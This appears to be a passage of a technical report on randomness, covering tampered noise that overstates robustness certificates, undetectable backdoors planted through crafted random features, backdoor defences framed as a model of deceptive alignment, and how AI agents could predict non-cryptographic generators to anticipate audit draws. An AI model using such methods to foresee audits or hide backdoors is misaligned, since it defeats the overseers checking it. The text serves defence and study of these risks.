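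Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to other proof systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved. He also analyses the simple repair of computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of the program. He proves that the repaired system is as sound as the same protocol applied directly to the statement. The repair therefore removes the weakness introduced by generating the statement, but not any weakness already in the protocol.

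Bruce Schneier writes in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Schneier on Security, that the 2025 result is exciting in theory, but he doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks because the situations it requires are still highly contrived. The method is still being standardized, and Orrù and Yun published the latest draft specification, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, on November 2, 2026.

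Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that the method can work without the judge's coins, under strong assumptions about functions that are quick to compute but hard to compute with little memory. Under these assumptions, every problem in PSPACE has a deterministic verifier that no efficient adversary can mislead. If NP and PSPACE differ, some of these verifiers must accept false proofs, but an adversary has only a negligible chance of finding one, even if it runs somewhat longer than the honest prover, which needs exponential time.

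This guarantee covers only adversaries that start without stored advice, since a stored false proof would defeat the verifier. The weights of a trained AI could contain such advice. Applying the result to an AI would therefore require counting the computation used to train it, as well as the time it spends on the proof.

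## Certificates and training runs built on tampered random numbers

People who rely on random numbers in machine learning usually get them from someone else, such as the author of a software library, a cloud service or the company that trains the model. A supplier who gains from a particular result might tamper with the numbers, which is a different danger from someone predicting numbers that were generated properly.

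This has happened in cryptography. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) recounts the history of Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed into official standards in the 2000s. Whoever chose the generator's constants could keep a secret number that let them predict its later output from a short stretch of earlier output, while prediction remained infeasible for everyone else. Researchers had raised doubts by 2005, but the security company RSA still made the generator the default in its BSAFE encryption library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA project for covertly weakening encryption standards.

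### What a smoothing certificate promises

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that none exist within a certain distance of a given input. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which gives the answer that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

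g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c],

where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g gives the same answer everywhere within the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Moving the input by a distance r moves all its noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the leading answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These probabilities are equal when r = R, which gives the formula, and the leading answer stays ahead at any smaller distance.

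Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it. She might run f on 10,000 noisy copies of the input, count how often it gives the leading answer, and use a standard statistical method to calculate a lower bound on pA with 99.9 percent confidence. She treats all other answers as a single runner-up, so pB = 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. If tampered noise inflates the estimate to 0.999, the radius becomes about 1.55. The user then relies on the answer for changes of up to 1.55, although an adversarial example may exist just beyond 1.16.

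The noise has to follow the right distribution but doesn't have to be secret, so a sound pseudorandom generator is enough for the certificate. The hypothetical distinguisher in the replacement argument can have the true pA for a given input built in, so it can detect an overstated radius. The upper bound on the chance of an overstatement therefore rises only from 0.1 percent to 0.1 percent plus the generator's error e.

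Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* that the certificate covers an ideal smoothed classifier, which averages over all possible noise, while the one people run takes a majority vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. They attacked smoothed image classifiers with three methods that use only the classifier's answers. The attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radius, and using fewer noisy copies made the attacks harder still, because the answers near a class boundary kept varying.

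An attacker who knew the noise in advance could look for a small change to the input that flips the outcome of those particular votes, and the certificate doesn't rule out such a change. So in deployment, whoever supplies the input should not be able to predict the noise beforehand.

### Overstated certificates

Dahiya and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls the noise. They certified 500 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each. They first replaced the normal distribution with others. With uniform noise, the classifier got only 128 of the 374 images it had classified correctly with normal noise, a drop that a user would notice.

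Then they altered the generator itself, PCG64, which is the default in the numerical library NumPy. It produces 64 bits at a time for conversion into normally distributed numbers. One kind of alteration made the noise lopsided, another pulled it towards zero, and a third pushed it away from zero. They made each kind at several strengths.

| Alteration | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images overstated by a factor of 1.5 or more | Images still classified correctly (of 374) | Frequency tests passed (of 1,000) |
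|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, strongest | 81 times | 28% | 287 | 0 |
| Lopsided, mildest | 18 times | 9% | 363 | 299 |
| Towards zero, strongest | 41 times | 26% | 349 | 0 |
| Towards zero, mildest | 6 times | 7% | 369 | 309 |
| Away from zero, strongest | 2 times | 4% | 361 | 0 |

The factor of 81 comes from a single image and is less serious than it sounds, because the correct radius for that image was already too small to guarantee much. Even if the model classifies all 10,000 noisy copies the same way, the statistical lower bound on pA is only about 0.9993, so no certified radius in this experiment could exceed 3.2σ, or 0.8. For an 81-fold overstatement to fit under that limit, the correct radius must have been about 0.01 or less.

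The share of images with substantially overstated radii matters more. In Cohen's tests on a larger image collection, attackers succeeded 17 percent of the time when allowed changes of 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53 percent at twice the radius.

### What statistical tests can and cannot find

The US standards agency NIST publishes a suite of 15 tests for random bits. Dahiya and colleagues report that their attack evades these tests, but their detailed results show that this depends on the attack's strength and the number of bits tested. The last column of the table shows results for the frequency test, which compares the numbers of 0s and 1s, on streams of a million bits. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980 times in 1,000, so even the mildest versions of the attack clearly fail. On streams of up to about 100,000 bits, however, the mildest lopsided and towards-zero versions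 mostly passed, and NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for this test.

The bias is easier to detect in a longer stream of bits. The strongest lopsided version fixes one bit in every 64 at 0, so 1s make up 49.2 percent of the stream instead of 50. The shortage of 1s is about 15.6 standard deviations in a million bits, but only half a standard deviation in a thousand. The mildest version interferes with about one number in ten. Its shortage is about 3.1 standard deviations in a million bits, but about 1 standard deviation in 100,000 bits, which is well within ordinary chance.

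Testing the finished noise works better for some alterations, but no single test is reliable. The Shapiro–Wilk test for normality, applied to 5,000 numbers, detected every lopsided version but missed the mildest of those that pulled the noise towards zero. All six normality tests rejected every altered generator only when given 100,000 numbers, and at that size one of them also rejected the unaltered PCG64.

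Passing is also weak evidence that an adversary cannot predict the numbers. NumPy's PCG64 passes the whole NIST suite, but *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) notes that none of NumPy's generators is cryptographically secure. And if a supplier uses a sound cryptographic generator but secretly keeps the seed, no efficient test of the output can reveal this.

A supplier who can choose only the seed gains little in the example with σ = 0.5 and a true radius of 1.16, because sound noise gives nearly the same count whatever the seed. An ordinary seed leads to a certified radius of about 1.11, which is below the true radius because the statistical bound is cautious. If the supplier tries a million seeds and reports the best one, the certified radius rises to about 1.20, which overstates the true radius by 3 percent. An altered distribution can cause a far larger overstatement.

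### Defending the generator

Dahiya and colleagues want machine-learning standards to require testing the distribution a program uses, with several normality tests and about 100,000 samples. They also want outsiders to be able to inspect a generator's design, and they argue that developers should treat the code that converts random bits into normally distributed numbers as critical to security. Continuous testing is impractical because the NIST suite takes hours to run. Many machine-learning programs also draw too many random numbers for the elaborate generators that cryptographers use for keys to be practical.

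A user with access to the classifier can check a certificate more simply by repeating the estimate with noise from a generator she trusts. This takes another 10,000 runs per image, but she doesn't need to find out what was wrong with the original noise.

Three years later, Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the generators in common machine-learning software and found no framework that ran its generator through a full set of statistical tests. By default, PyTorch takes its seed from the operating system's pool of physical randomness, JAX requires the user to supply one, and Keras starts from the same fixed text every time.

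These weaknesses matter most for differential privacy, which adds noise to results computed from personal data so that the results reveal little about any one person. Anyone who can reconstruct the noise can subtract it. One library for training across many participants seeds some of this noise from the server's clock. A participant who knows the server's starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try.

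Privacy noise therefore has to be correctly distributed and stay secret for as long as the data are sensitive. Tools that audit privacy by estimating the probabilities of different outputs can't detect a loss of secrecy, because the noise still has the right distribution. Only two of the privacy libraries in the survey offered cryptographically secure noise, and one of those relied on an add-on that had not been updated since 2021.

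Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that finds where a program uses random numbers and replaces insecure calls as the program runs. Checking the source code in advance slowed programs moderately, while testing the numbers during the run slowed them much more.

### An honest training run on crafted random numbers

A user can recheck a certificate with better noise, but a trained model still depends on the random numbers used to train it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell guaranteed approvals on the side, so it needs a backdoor, a secret way to reverse the classifier's decision by slightly changing an application.

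One of their constructions uses random Fourier features, a well-known method of machine learning. Each feature is a wave-like function of the input x:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a list of d independent normal random numbers, one for each number in the input x, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. To compute ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, each number in gᵢ is multiplied by the matching number in x and the products are added. Training finds the weights wᵢ but never changes the features, and the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x) determines the classifier's output.

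The dishonest company runs this algorithm correctly on the bank's data, but it draws the lists gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input therefore turns every feature into almost exactly its negative. The weighted sum then changes sign too, whatever weights the training found, so correct training on untampered data offers no protection.

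The theorem assumes that the classifier's score is never too close to zero. Under this assumption, for any data distribution and any constant c, the company can reverse every decision by changing at most d^(1/c) of the d numbers in an input, by a total distance of 2d^(1/(2c)). No efficient inspector can tell the model from an honestly trained one with more than negligible advantage, even if the inspector sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used.

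The proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems is too hard for efficient quantum algorithms on some lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The first problem is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector. The second is to find a full set of lattice vectors that point in independent directions and are approximately as short as possible. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the hardness of problems like these.

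For an input of a million numbers and c = 3, the company would change at most 100 of them, by a total distance of 20. But the theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, and doesn't establish anything definite for an input of this size. The hidden lattice problem would have only 100 dimensions, while practical lattice cryptography uses several hundred, so a careful attacker would have to make larger changes.

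The bank might demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The company could supply a valid proof, but it would protect the bank only if it also covered where the random numbers came from.

### Limits of the result and later work

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability separately for inspectors who can only query a model and for those who can read all of it. For inspectors who can only query, they show how to put a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures, assuming only that one-way functions exist. For those who can read everything, their proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of untrained random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) stresses how much this setting helps the proof, because the distribution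 that honest weights should follow is known, which is not the case for a trained model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who sees a single application before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one version from the other. They leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training.

A later, more serious objection comes from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), which reports that outsiders without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as good as the company's. If so, the company's hidden key gives it no real advantage.

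Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deep networks that does give its owner an advantage. The first layer must be a fixed m × n matrix of normally distributed random numbers, with m much smaller than n. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The owner knows a secret vector z such that the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, even though they are far apart. Such pairs could make a security system treat two different things as the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no outsider can efficiently find a pair of far-apart inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

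Here even an inspector with unlimited computation learns almost nothing from the model. The inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, that is 1 percent, so an inspector judging whether a model is honest, when honest and dishonest models are equally likely, would be right at most about 50.5 percent of the time. Honest matrices almost certainly have such vectors too. The dishonest trainer differs in knowing one, and inspecting the weights cannot show what the trainer knows. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the same method to prove that it trained a model.

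Other researchers have moved towards models that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* hides backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) hides them in modern networks. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resistance of the 2026 paper's backdoors to several defences as an experimental result. Another approach, from 2024, also covers language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.

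### Indistinguishability on either side

The replacement argument only partly applies to the crafted features. Any efficient test the bank can run without the key, including a test of accuracy, gives about the same result as it would on an honest model. But the harm occurs when the company uses its key, which it draws together with the features. The imaginary distinguisher receives only the features, so it can't simulate what the company does, just as it couldn't simulate an AI that had read the seed.

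Computational indistinguishability lets a short seed safely replace a long run of coin tosses when the seed is known only to the user or to nobody. But if a dishonest supplier holds a secret about the numbers, the same property prevents the user from noticing the tampering.

Since the bank can't detect the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralizing it by smoothing. For a model whose output h(x) lies between −1 and 1, the bank averages the output over random noise of standard deviation σ. The averaged outputs for two inputs x and y then differ by at most

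(e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖,

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. To guarantee a difference below 0.25, σ has to be about 15 times the distance that the backdoor moves an input. More noise makes the model less accurate, and a company that knows σ can prepare a backdoor with larger changes. The bank also has to generate the noise itself. If it takes its noise from the same company, the company can undermine the remedy too.

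### A trigger drawn at random

An inspector examining a model has no particular input to look at. A monitor that checks each input as it arrives has an easier task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from a known class of functions that answer 0 or 1.
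2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer at x* but differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defense depends on the attacker having to commit to f before the trigger is drawn. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could let f answer 1 only at the trigger, and f* only at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with a different random input, and could only guess which function it was. The defender would lose the protection of this order if the trigger came from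 a generator whose seed the attacker already knew.

For a defender with unlimited computation, the best chance of being right depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. That chance is about 1 minus a constant times ε × (VC dimension), and never less than one half.

The defender evaluates the suspect function on somewhat fewer than 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns from these outputs alone, and predicts the output on the input in question. It repeats this with new random inputs and takes a majority vote. The attacker changed so few outputs that most samples contain none of the changed ones, so the prediction usually matches f. If the prediction differs from the suspect function's output, the defender raises the alarm. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million,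 each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender is wrong at most about 0.15 percent of the time.

The general method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a polynomial-time defence exists for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. For some classes, such as decision trees, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree computes its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. The monitor only has to count the tests and flag the input if there are too many, because a backdoor that affects few inputs has to lie at the end of a long series. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint more than 30 tests deep.

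If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence for general polynomial-size circuits can do noticeably better than guessing. In the proof, f uses a key hidden in its scrambled code to compute a pseudorandom bit for each input, and f* flips the bit at the trigger. The defender can't tell which bit belongs there. Anyone with the original key could compute it, so pseudorandomness again protects whoever holds the secret.

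Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well while it recognises signs of training and badly otherwise. They point out that the comparison fails in one respect, because a deceptive system's triggers arise from the training data and the model's design rather than from a random draw. A defence that learns a fresh copy of the system may also reproduce the deception, since the deception came from a similar learning process. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a function arrives at its answer, as the one for decision trees does.

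### Seeds that no one party controls

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to keep a dishonest trainer from crafting its random numbers. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly if at least one is honest.

To generate a seed together, the company can pick a random 128-bit number and send the bank a hash of it. The bank replies with its own random number, the company reveals its number, and both add the two numbers modulo 2^128. The hash prevents the company from changing its number afterwards and the bank from seeing that number before replying, so the sum is uniform if either of them chose at random. A public generator then expands the seed into all the random numbers for the training run.

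The company learns the seed first, so if it dislikes the result, it can refuse to reveal its number and claim a crash. If the bank accepts ten such claims, the company can choose among eleven seeds. The bank should therefore treat a refusal as a failure rather than start again.

A company that publishes the hash of a seed it chose alone proves only that it didn't change the seed later. It may have tried a million seeds before choosing one. For the deep-network backdoor, trying many seeds is hopeless, because an honestly generated first layer fits a given secret vector with a probability of only about 2^−n. The company could instead keep the layer it has and search for a vector that fits it, which should be infeasible if the layer is truly random. But the definition of a pseudorandom generator doesn't guarantee that this search stays infeasible for someone who knows the seed. That guarantee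 requires a further assumption about the particular generator, much as the Fiat–Shamir method requires one about its hash function.

The company also has to finalize its code and data before anyone draws the seed. According to Prabhu and colleagues, an attacker who controls the order of training examples can insert a backdoor. A company that knows the seed in advance knows how the program will shuffle the examples, so it may be able to arrange them to produce an order that inserts a backdoor.

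Even if the company knows the seed, it is suitable for setting a model's initial weights, but not for choosing which of the company's answers to audit or for hiding personal data from the company. The bank also has to check the code that turns the seed's bits into normally distributed numbers, because Dahiya's alterations could be made there too. It also needs evidence that the company used the seed. It could get this by repeating the whole run, which would be expensive, or from a cryptographic proof, which requires much more computation than the training itself.

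Even a complete proof covers only the case in which the bank specifies the algorithm and the data and the company supplies the computing power. Most clients also pay for expertise and let the company choose the model's design and training data. The company can then put a backdoor in either one, even if it doesn't tamper with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.

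## How well AI systems predict real generators

Most machine-learning programs use random number generators designed more for speed and good statistics than for resisting an adversary. NumPy uses a permuted congruential generator by default. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on CPUs and Philox on GPUs. TensorFlow also uses Philox, and JAX uses a related generator called Threefry. None of these generators is cryptographic, so a developer who picks audit samples with these libraries' standard functions depends on the AI not working out the sequence. Recent experiments test whether neural networks can work out such sequences from the output alone.

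### Learning the simplest generators

A linear congruential generator computes each number from the one before:

x_{t+1} = (a·x_t + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means taking the remainder after division by m. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a first number of 1, it produces

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

and then starts again. The list looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, the remainders after division by 4 repeat every four places, and numbers eight places apart always differ by 8. In binary, the last digit has a period of 2, the last two digits together have a period of 4, and so on. Anyone who notices this can write down the second half of the list from the first.

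Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next number in such sequences. They tested the networks on values of a and c that were not in the training data. When m was the same in training and testing, the networks succeeded for moduli up to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. For m = 2,048, a single-layer network was enough.

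That single-layer network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, but it learned to represent the numbers by their binary digits. To predict the next number, it looked back 2^k places and copied the last k digits, which repeat every 2^k places. Numbers 2^k places apart follow a simpler pattern, which it used to work out the remaining digits. Its accuracy rose in steps along each sequence, at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers and so on, as it could look further back. For moduli that are not powers of two, the networks learned to factorize the modulus and use digits based on its prime factors.

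Predicting sequences with a modulus that never appeared in training was harder. The networks could do it for moduli up to 2^16, but only with at least three layers. They first estimated the modulus from the numbers they were given, then used its prime factors as before.

Algebra is a much better attack. Anyone who knows that m is 16 can find the rule behind the example from its first three numbers. The differences between them are 7 and 3, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16, which gives a = 5 and then c = 3. The experiments are still informative because the networks learned the formula from examples instead of being given it.

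### Scrambled outputs

Permuted congruential generators use the same formula to update a number called the state, but they don't output the state itself. To produce an output, they shift, mix and rotate the state's bits and discard some of them.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on four types of generator, three of them permuted and one that only discards the low bits. The states had 16 bits and the outputs 8, so a random guess would be right 0.4 percent of the time. A model trained on all four types predicted more than 90 percent of outputs correctly after seeing 512 values from a sequence. Models trained on a single type were nearly perfect after 128 values. All test sequences used values of the multiplier a and increment c that were absent from the training data.

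Even when a 16-bit linear congruential generator output only the top bit of its state, a network predicted that bit with 95 percent accuracy by the 256th value. This is relevant to an audit in which the agent learns only whether each item was selected, which is also one bit per item.

Networks had to see more values to predict generators with larger states. To reach 90 percent accuracy, a network needed about ½√m values, where m is the number of possible states. That is 128 values for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state, the largest Tao and Barkeshli tried. From 20 bits upwards, networks made almost no progress within the training budget unless they started from a network trained on a generator with a smaller state.

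NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state. If the same rule held at that size, a network would need 2^63 values, or about 74 exabytes of output. Extrapolating from 22 bits to 128 is very uncertain, but these experiments give no reason to think a transformer could learn NumPy's generator from its output alone.

In 2020, Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues used a different method to recover the full state of the 128-bit generator from 512 bytes of output, using at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. Their attack requires knowing the modulus and multiplier, which Tao and Barkeshli's networks did not need, but an agent could look them up in NumPy's public code.

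The Mersenne Twister has a much larger state, of 19,937 bits, but is much easier to break. Each output bit is a sum, modulo 2, of certain bits of the state, so a predictor can recover the state from 624 full 32-bit outputs by solving linear equations. Suppose an auditor uses this generator to pick from 1,024 files, allowing repeats, and publishes the picks in order. If each pick reveals ten bits of an output, about 2,000 picks contain as many bits as the state. At 50 picks a day, an agent could predict nearly every later pick after 40 days.

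In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, Li and Zeng (2025) prove that a transformer with 17 layers can simulate the Mersenne Twister if it writes out intermediate steps. In their experiments, they reduced the 32-bit outputs to 8, 12 or 16 bits and trained a 12-layer network on 256 or 4,096 examples. It reached nearly perfect accuracy within about 2,000 training steps, but this was accuracy on the training data, which was small enough for the network to memorize easily. It almost certainly memorized the 8-bit sequences, because each contained only 256 numbers, too few to reveal a rule that links each number to one 624 places earlier.

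### Why these results do not extend to cryptographic generators

A 16-bit state has only 65,536 possible values, so a program can try them all, even if the generator is built on a strong cipher. Predicting a generator that small shows that a network can learn a pattern, but it is little evidence of how well the design would resist prediction at full size.

The networks also relied on patterns that cryptographic generators are designed not to have. The low binary digits repeated with short periods, so a network could predict part of a number early in training and improve from there. With a sound cryptographic generator, predicting even one bit slightly better than chance is infeasible, so training has no partial success to build on. Training first on a smaller generator wouldn't help if the full-sized one is sound, because anything useful the network carried over would let it predict the full-sized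 generator's output better than chance.

If a practical network could predict a cryptographic generator's next bit, the generator would be unsound by Yao's theorem. Failure to train such a network would be only weak evidence that the generator is sound, because Bouillaguet's attack succeeds at a size where training would probably fail.

An AI agent that can write programs would use the algebraic attack anyway. Developers can prevent this attack by taking audit draws from the operating system's cryptographic generator and keeping the fast generator for tasks like shuffling data, where nobody gains by predicting the order. Even security software sometimes uses the wrong generator. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* describes a digital signature library that could fall back on a non-cryptographic generator, which allowed attackers to recover private keys.

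### A 160-bit seed with 30 bits of freedom

A strong generator does not help if its seed is easy to guess. The clearest recent example comes from a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 and that many systems still use for digital signatures. Each curve has the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

and the number b comes from hashing a 160-bit seed. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, nearly all values of b should be secure, but someone might in principle have chosen one that made the encryption weak. The suspicion grew after the Snowden leaks. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced the seeds, recalled hashing a joke about himself and a colleague called Bob, but he had forgotten the exact words. Amateur investigators spent years looking for the phrase.

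There was no phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal model traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and paid out the bounty he had announced three years earlier. The procedure was simple:

1. Take the current time as a whole number of seconds and use it to start drand48, a standard generator on Unix systems.
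2. Produce 20 bytes, which make one candidate seed.
3. Hash the candidate and check whether it gives a valid curve. If not, produce the next 20 bytes.

The widely used curve P-256 comes from the 1,842nd candidate after 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. The procedure also produces about as many valid seeds that NIST never published as ones it did, which is still unexplained.

The generator, drand48, is a weak linear congruential generator with a 48-bit state, but the main problem was the small number of possible starting times. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2^25.9. If the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it, it had about 30 bits of freedom, as Valsorda calculates. A cryptographic generator started from the same clock would have given the agency no more. The seeds are 160 bits long, but their min-entropy must have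 been far lower, and hashing them added none.

Once someone suspects that the generator was seeded from the clock, the search is easy. Producing the first 2,000 candidates for every second of the two years takes about 2.5 trillion steps of the generator. A single processor core running a billion steps a second would finish in about 42 minutes. The hard part was thinking of the right procedure to test. Cook describes the work as brute force with some cleverness in choosing what to try, and does not take it as evidence that language models threaten encryption.

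Low min-entropy is reassuring here. The seeds were public from the start, so they didn't need to be unpredictable, and the only concern was that the NSA had chosen them to produce a weak curve. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how 70 bits of freedom might be enough to find a curve in a hypothetical weak class. With 30 bits, the NSA would have had about a trillionth as many seeds to choose from. A client who worries about a supplier tampering with a public seed should likewise want the supplier to have as few choices as possible.

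An auditor's seed has to be hard to guess. Researchers often use a small number such as 0 or 42, which is even easier to guess than the clock time. Valsorda points out that a roll of 20 dice has about 51.7 bits of entropy, so three such rolls are enough for a 128-bit seed.

### What different generators assume

The security of a cryptographic generator depends on a specific problem staying hard. Generators in everyday use depend on ciphers and hash functions, while those based on number theory or lattices are mainly of theoretical interest.

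| Generator | What has to be hard | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AES in counter mode | Telling AES output from random without the key | US standard |
| HMAC generator | Telling keyed SHA-2 hashes from random without the key | US standard |
| ChaCha20 | Telling ChaCha20 output from random without the key | Linux |
| Blum–Micali | Computing discrete logarithms | Theory |
| Blum–Blum–Shub | Factoring large numbers | Theory |
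| Lattice generators | Solving linear equations that contain small errors | Theory |

Nobody has proved any of these problems hard, and the evidence about them changed in 2026.

The Blum–Blum–Shub generator repeatedly squares a number modulo N, where N is the product of two large secret primes, and outputs the last bit of each result. Its security proof no longer holds if someone can factor N. Since 2020, the largest publicly factored number from the RSA factoring challenge had been 829 bits long. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two primes.

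Neither record needed a new factoring method. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 GPUs working at once. By the usual formula for the running time of the best known algorithm, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work, or roughly 900 GPU-years, which a large data centre could manage. A 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much, or about a trillion GPU-years. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) also considers 2,048-bit keys out of reach for ordinary computers. AI agents have made a known attack easier to carry out, so keys that were already too short have become unsafe sooner.

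Anthropic's November results are a theoretical advance with no immediate practical use. They concern structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. A quantum computer could solve certain problems on these lattices in time n^O(log n), where n measures the size of each structured component, which is much less than the exponential time cryptographers had expected.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an outside panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks when applied to the NIST standards. The panel estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The formula n^(log₂ n) gives only 2^64 for the standards, where n is 256, because it leaves out a constant in the exponent. The new attack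 also gains its advantage only as n grows, and the standards keep n fixed, adding components to reach higher security levels.

The panel expects the attack to improve soon but cannot say whether the improvements will threaten real systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement is more likely to expose their data than the attack is.

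Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. A lattice generator can use structured or unstructured lattices, so the choice now matters more. The results also don't help find the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide in a model's random features, because hiding them relies on the hardness of problems about unstructured lattices.

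**Ciphers.** Progress against AES matters more for everyday generators than either of these results. In July, Anthropic announced that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had improved an attack on a shortened version of AES-128, with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The Hacker News (2026) reports a 200- to 800-fold speedup. Even an 800-fold speedup against the full cipher would reduce its security by less than ten bits, and an attacker would still have to do work equivalent to trying about 2^118 keys.

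October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had little effect on any of these generators. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's version of the algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. CIRG mentions that other researchers have used the refutation to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers, but these attacks take only slightly less than exponential time.

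### How long the numbers have to stay unpredictable

Replacing an encryption system after a break does not protect messages that other people have already copied. Ryan gives this as the reason developers have adopted post-quantum encryption faster than post-quantum signatures. By contrast, a forger who breaks a signature system in 2040 can't use the break to impersonate someone in 2026. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography.

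An audit draw is more like a signature, because breaking the generator after the AI has committed its work doesn't help the AI. The auditor only has to replace the generator for future draws.

Suppose, for illustration, that a generator has a 1 percent chance of being broken in any given year and that everyone learns of the break at once. A message that has to stay secret for 30 years has a 26 percent chance of being exposed. A draw that has to stay unpredictable for one day has about a 0.003 percent chance of becoming predictable in that time. If one secret seed selects the training cases for a six-month run, the generator has to stay unbroken for the whole run, because a break in the fifth month would let the system predict the remaining selections. The chance of a break during those six months is about 0.5 percent.

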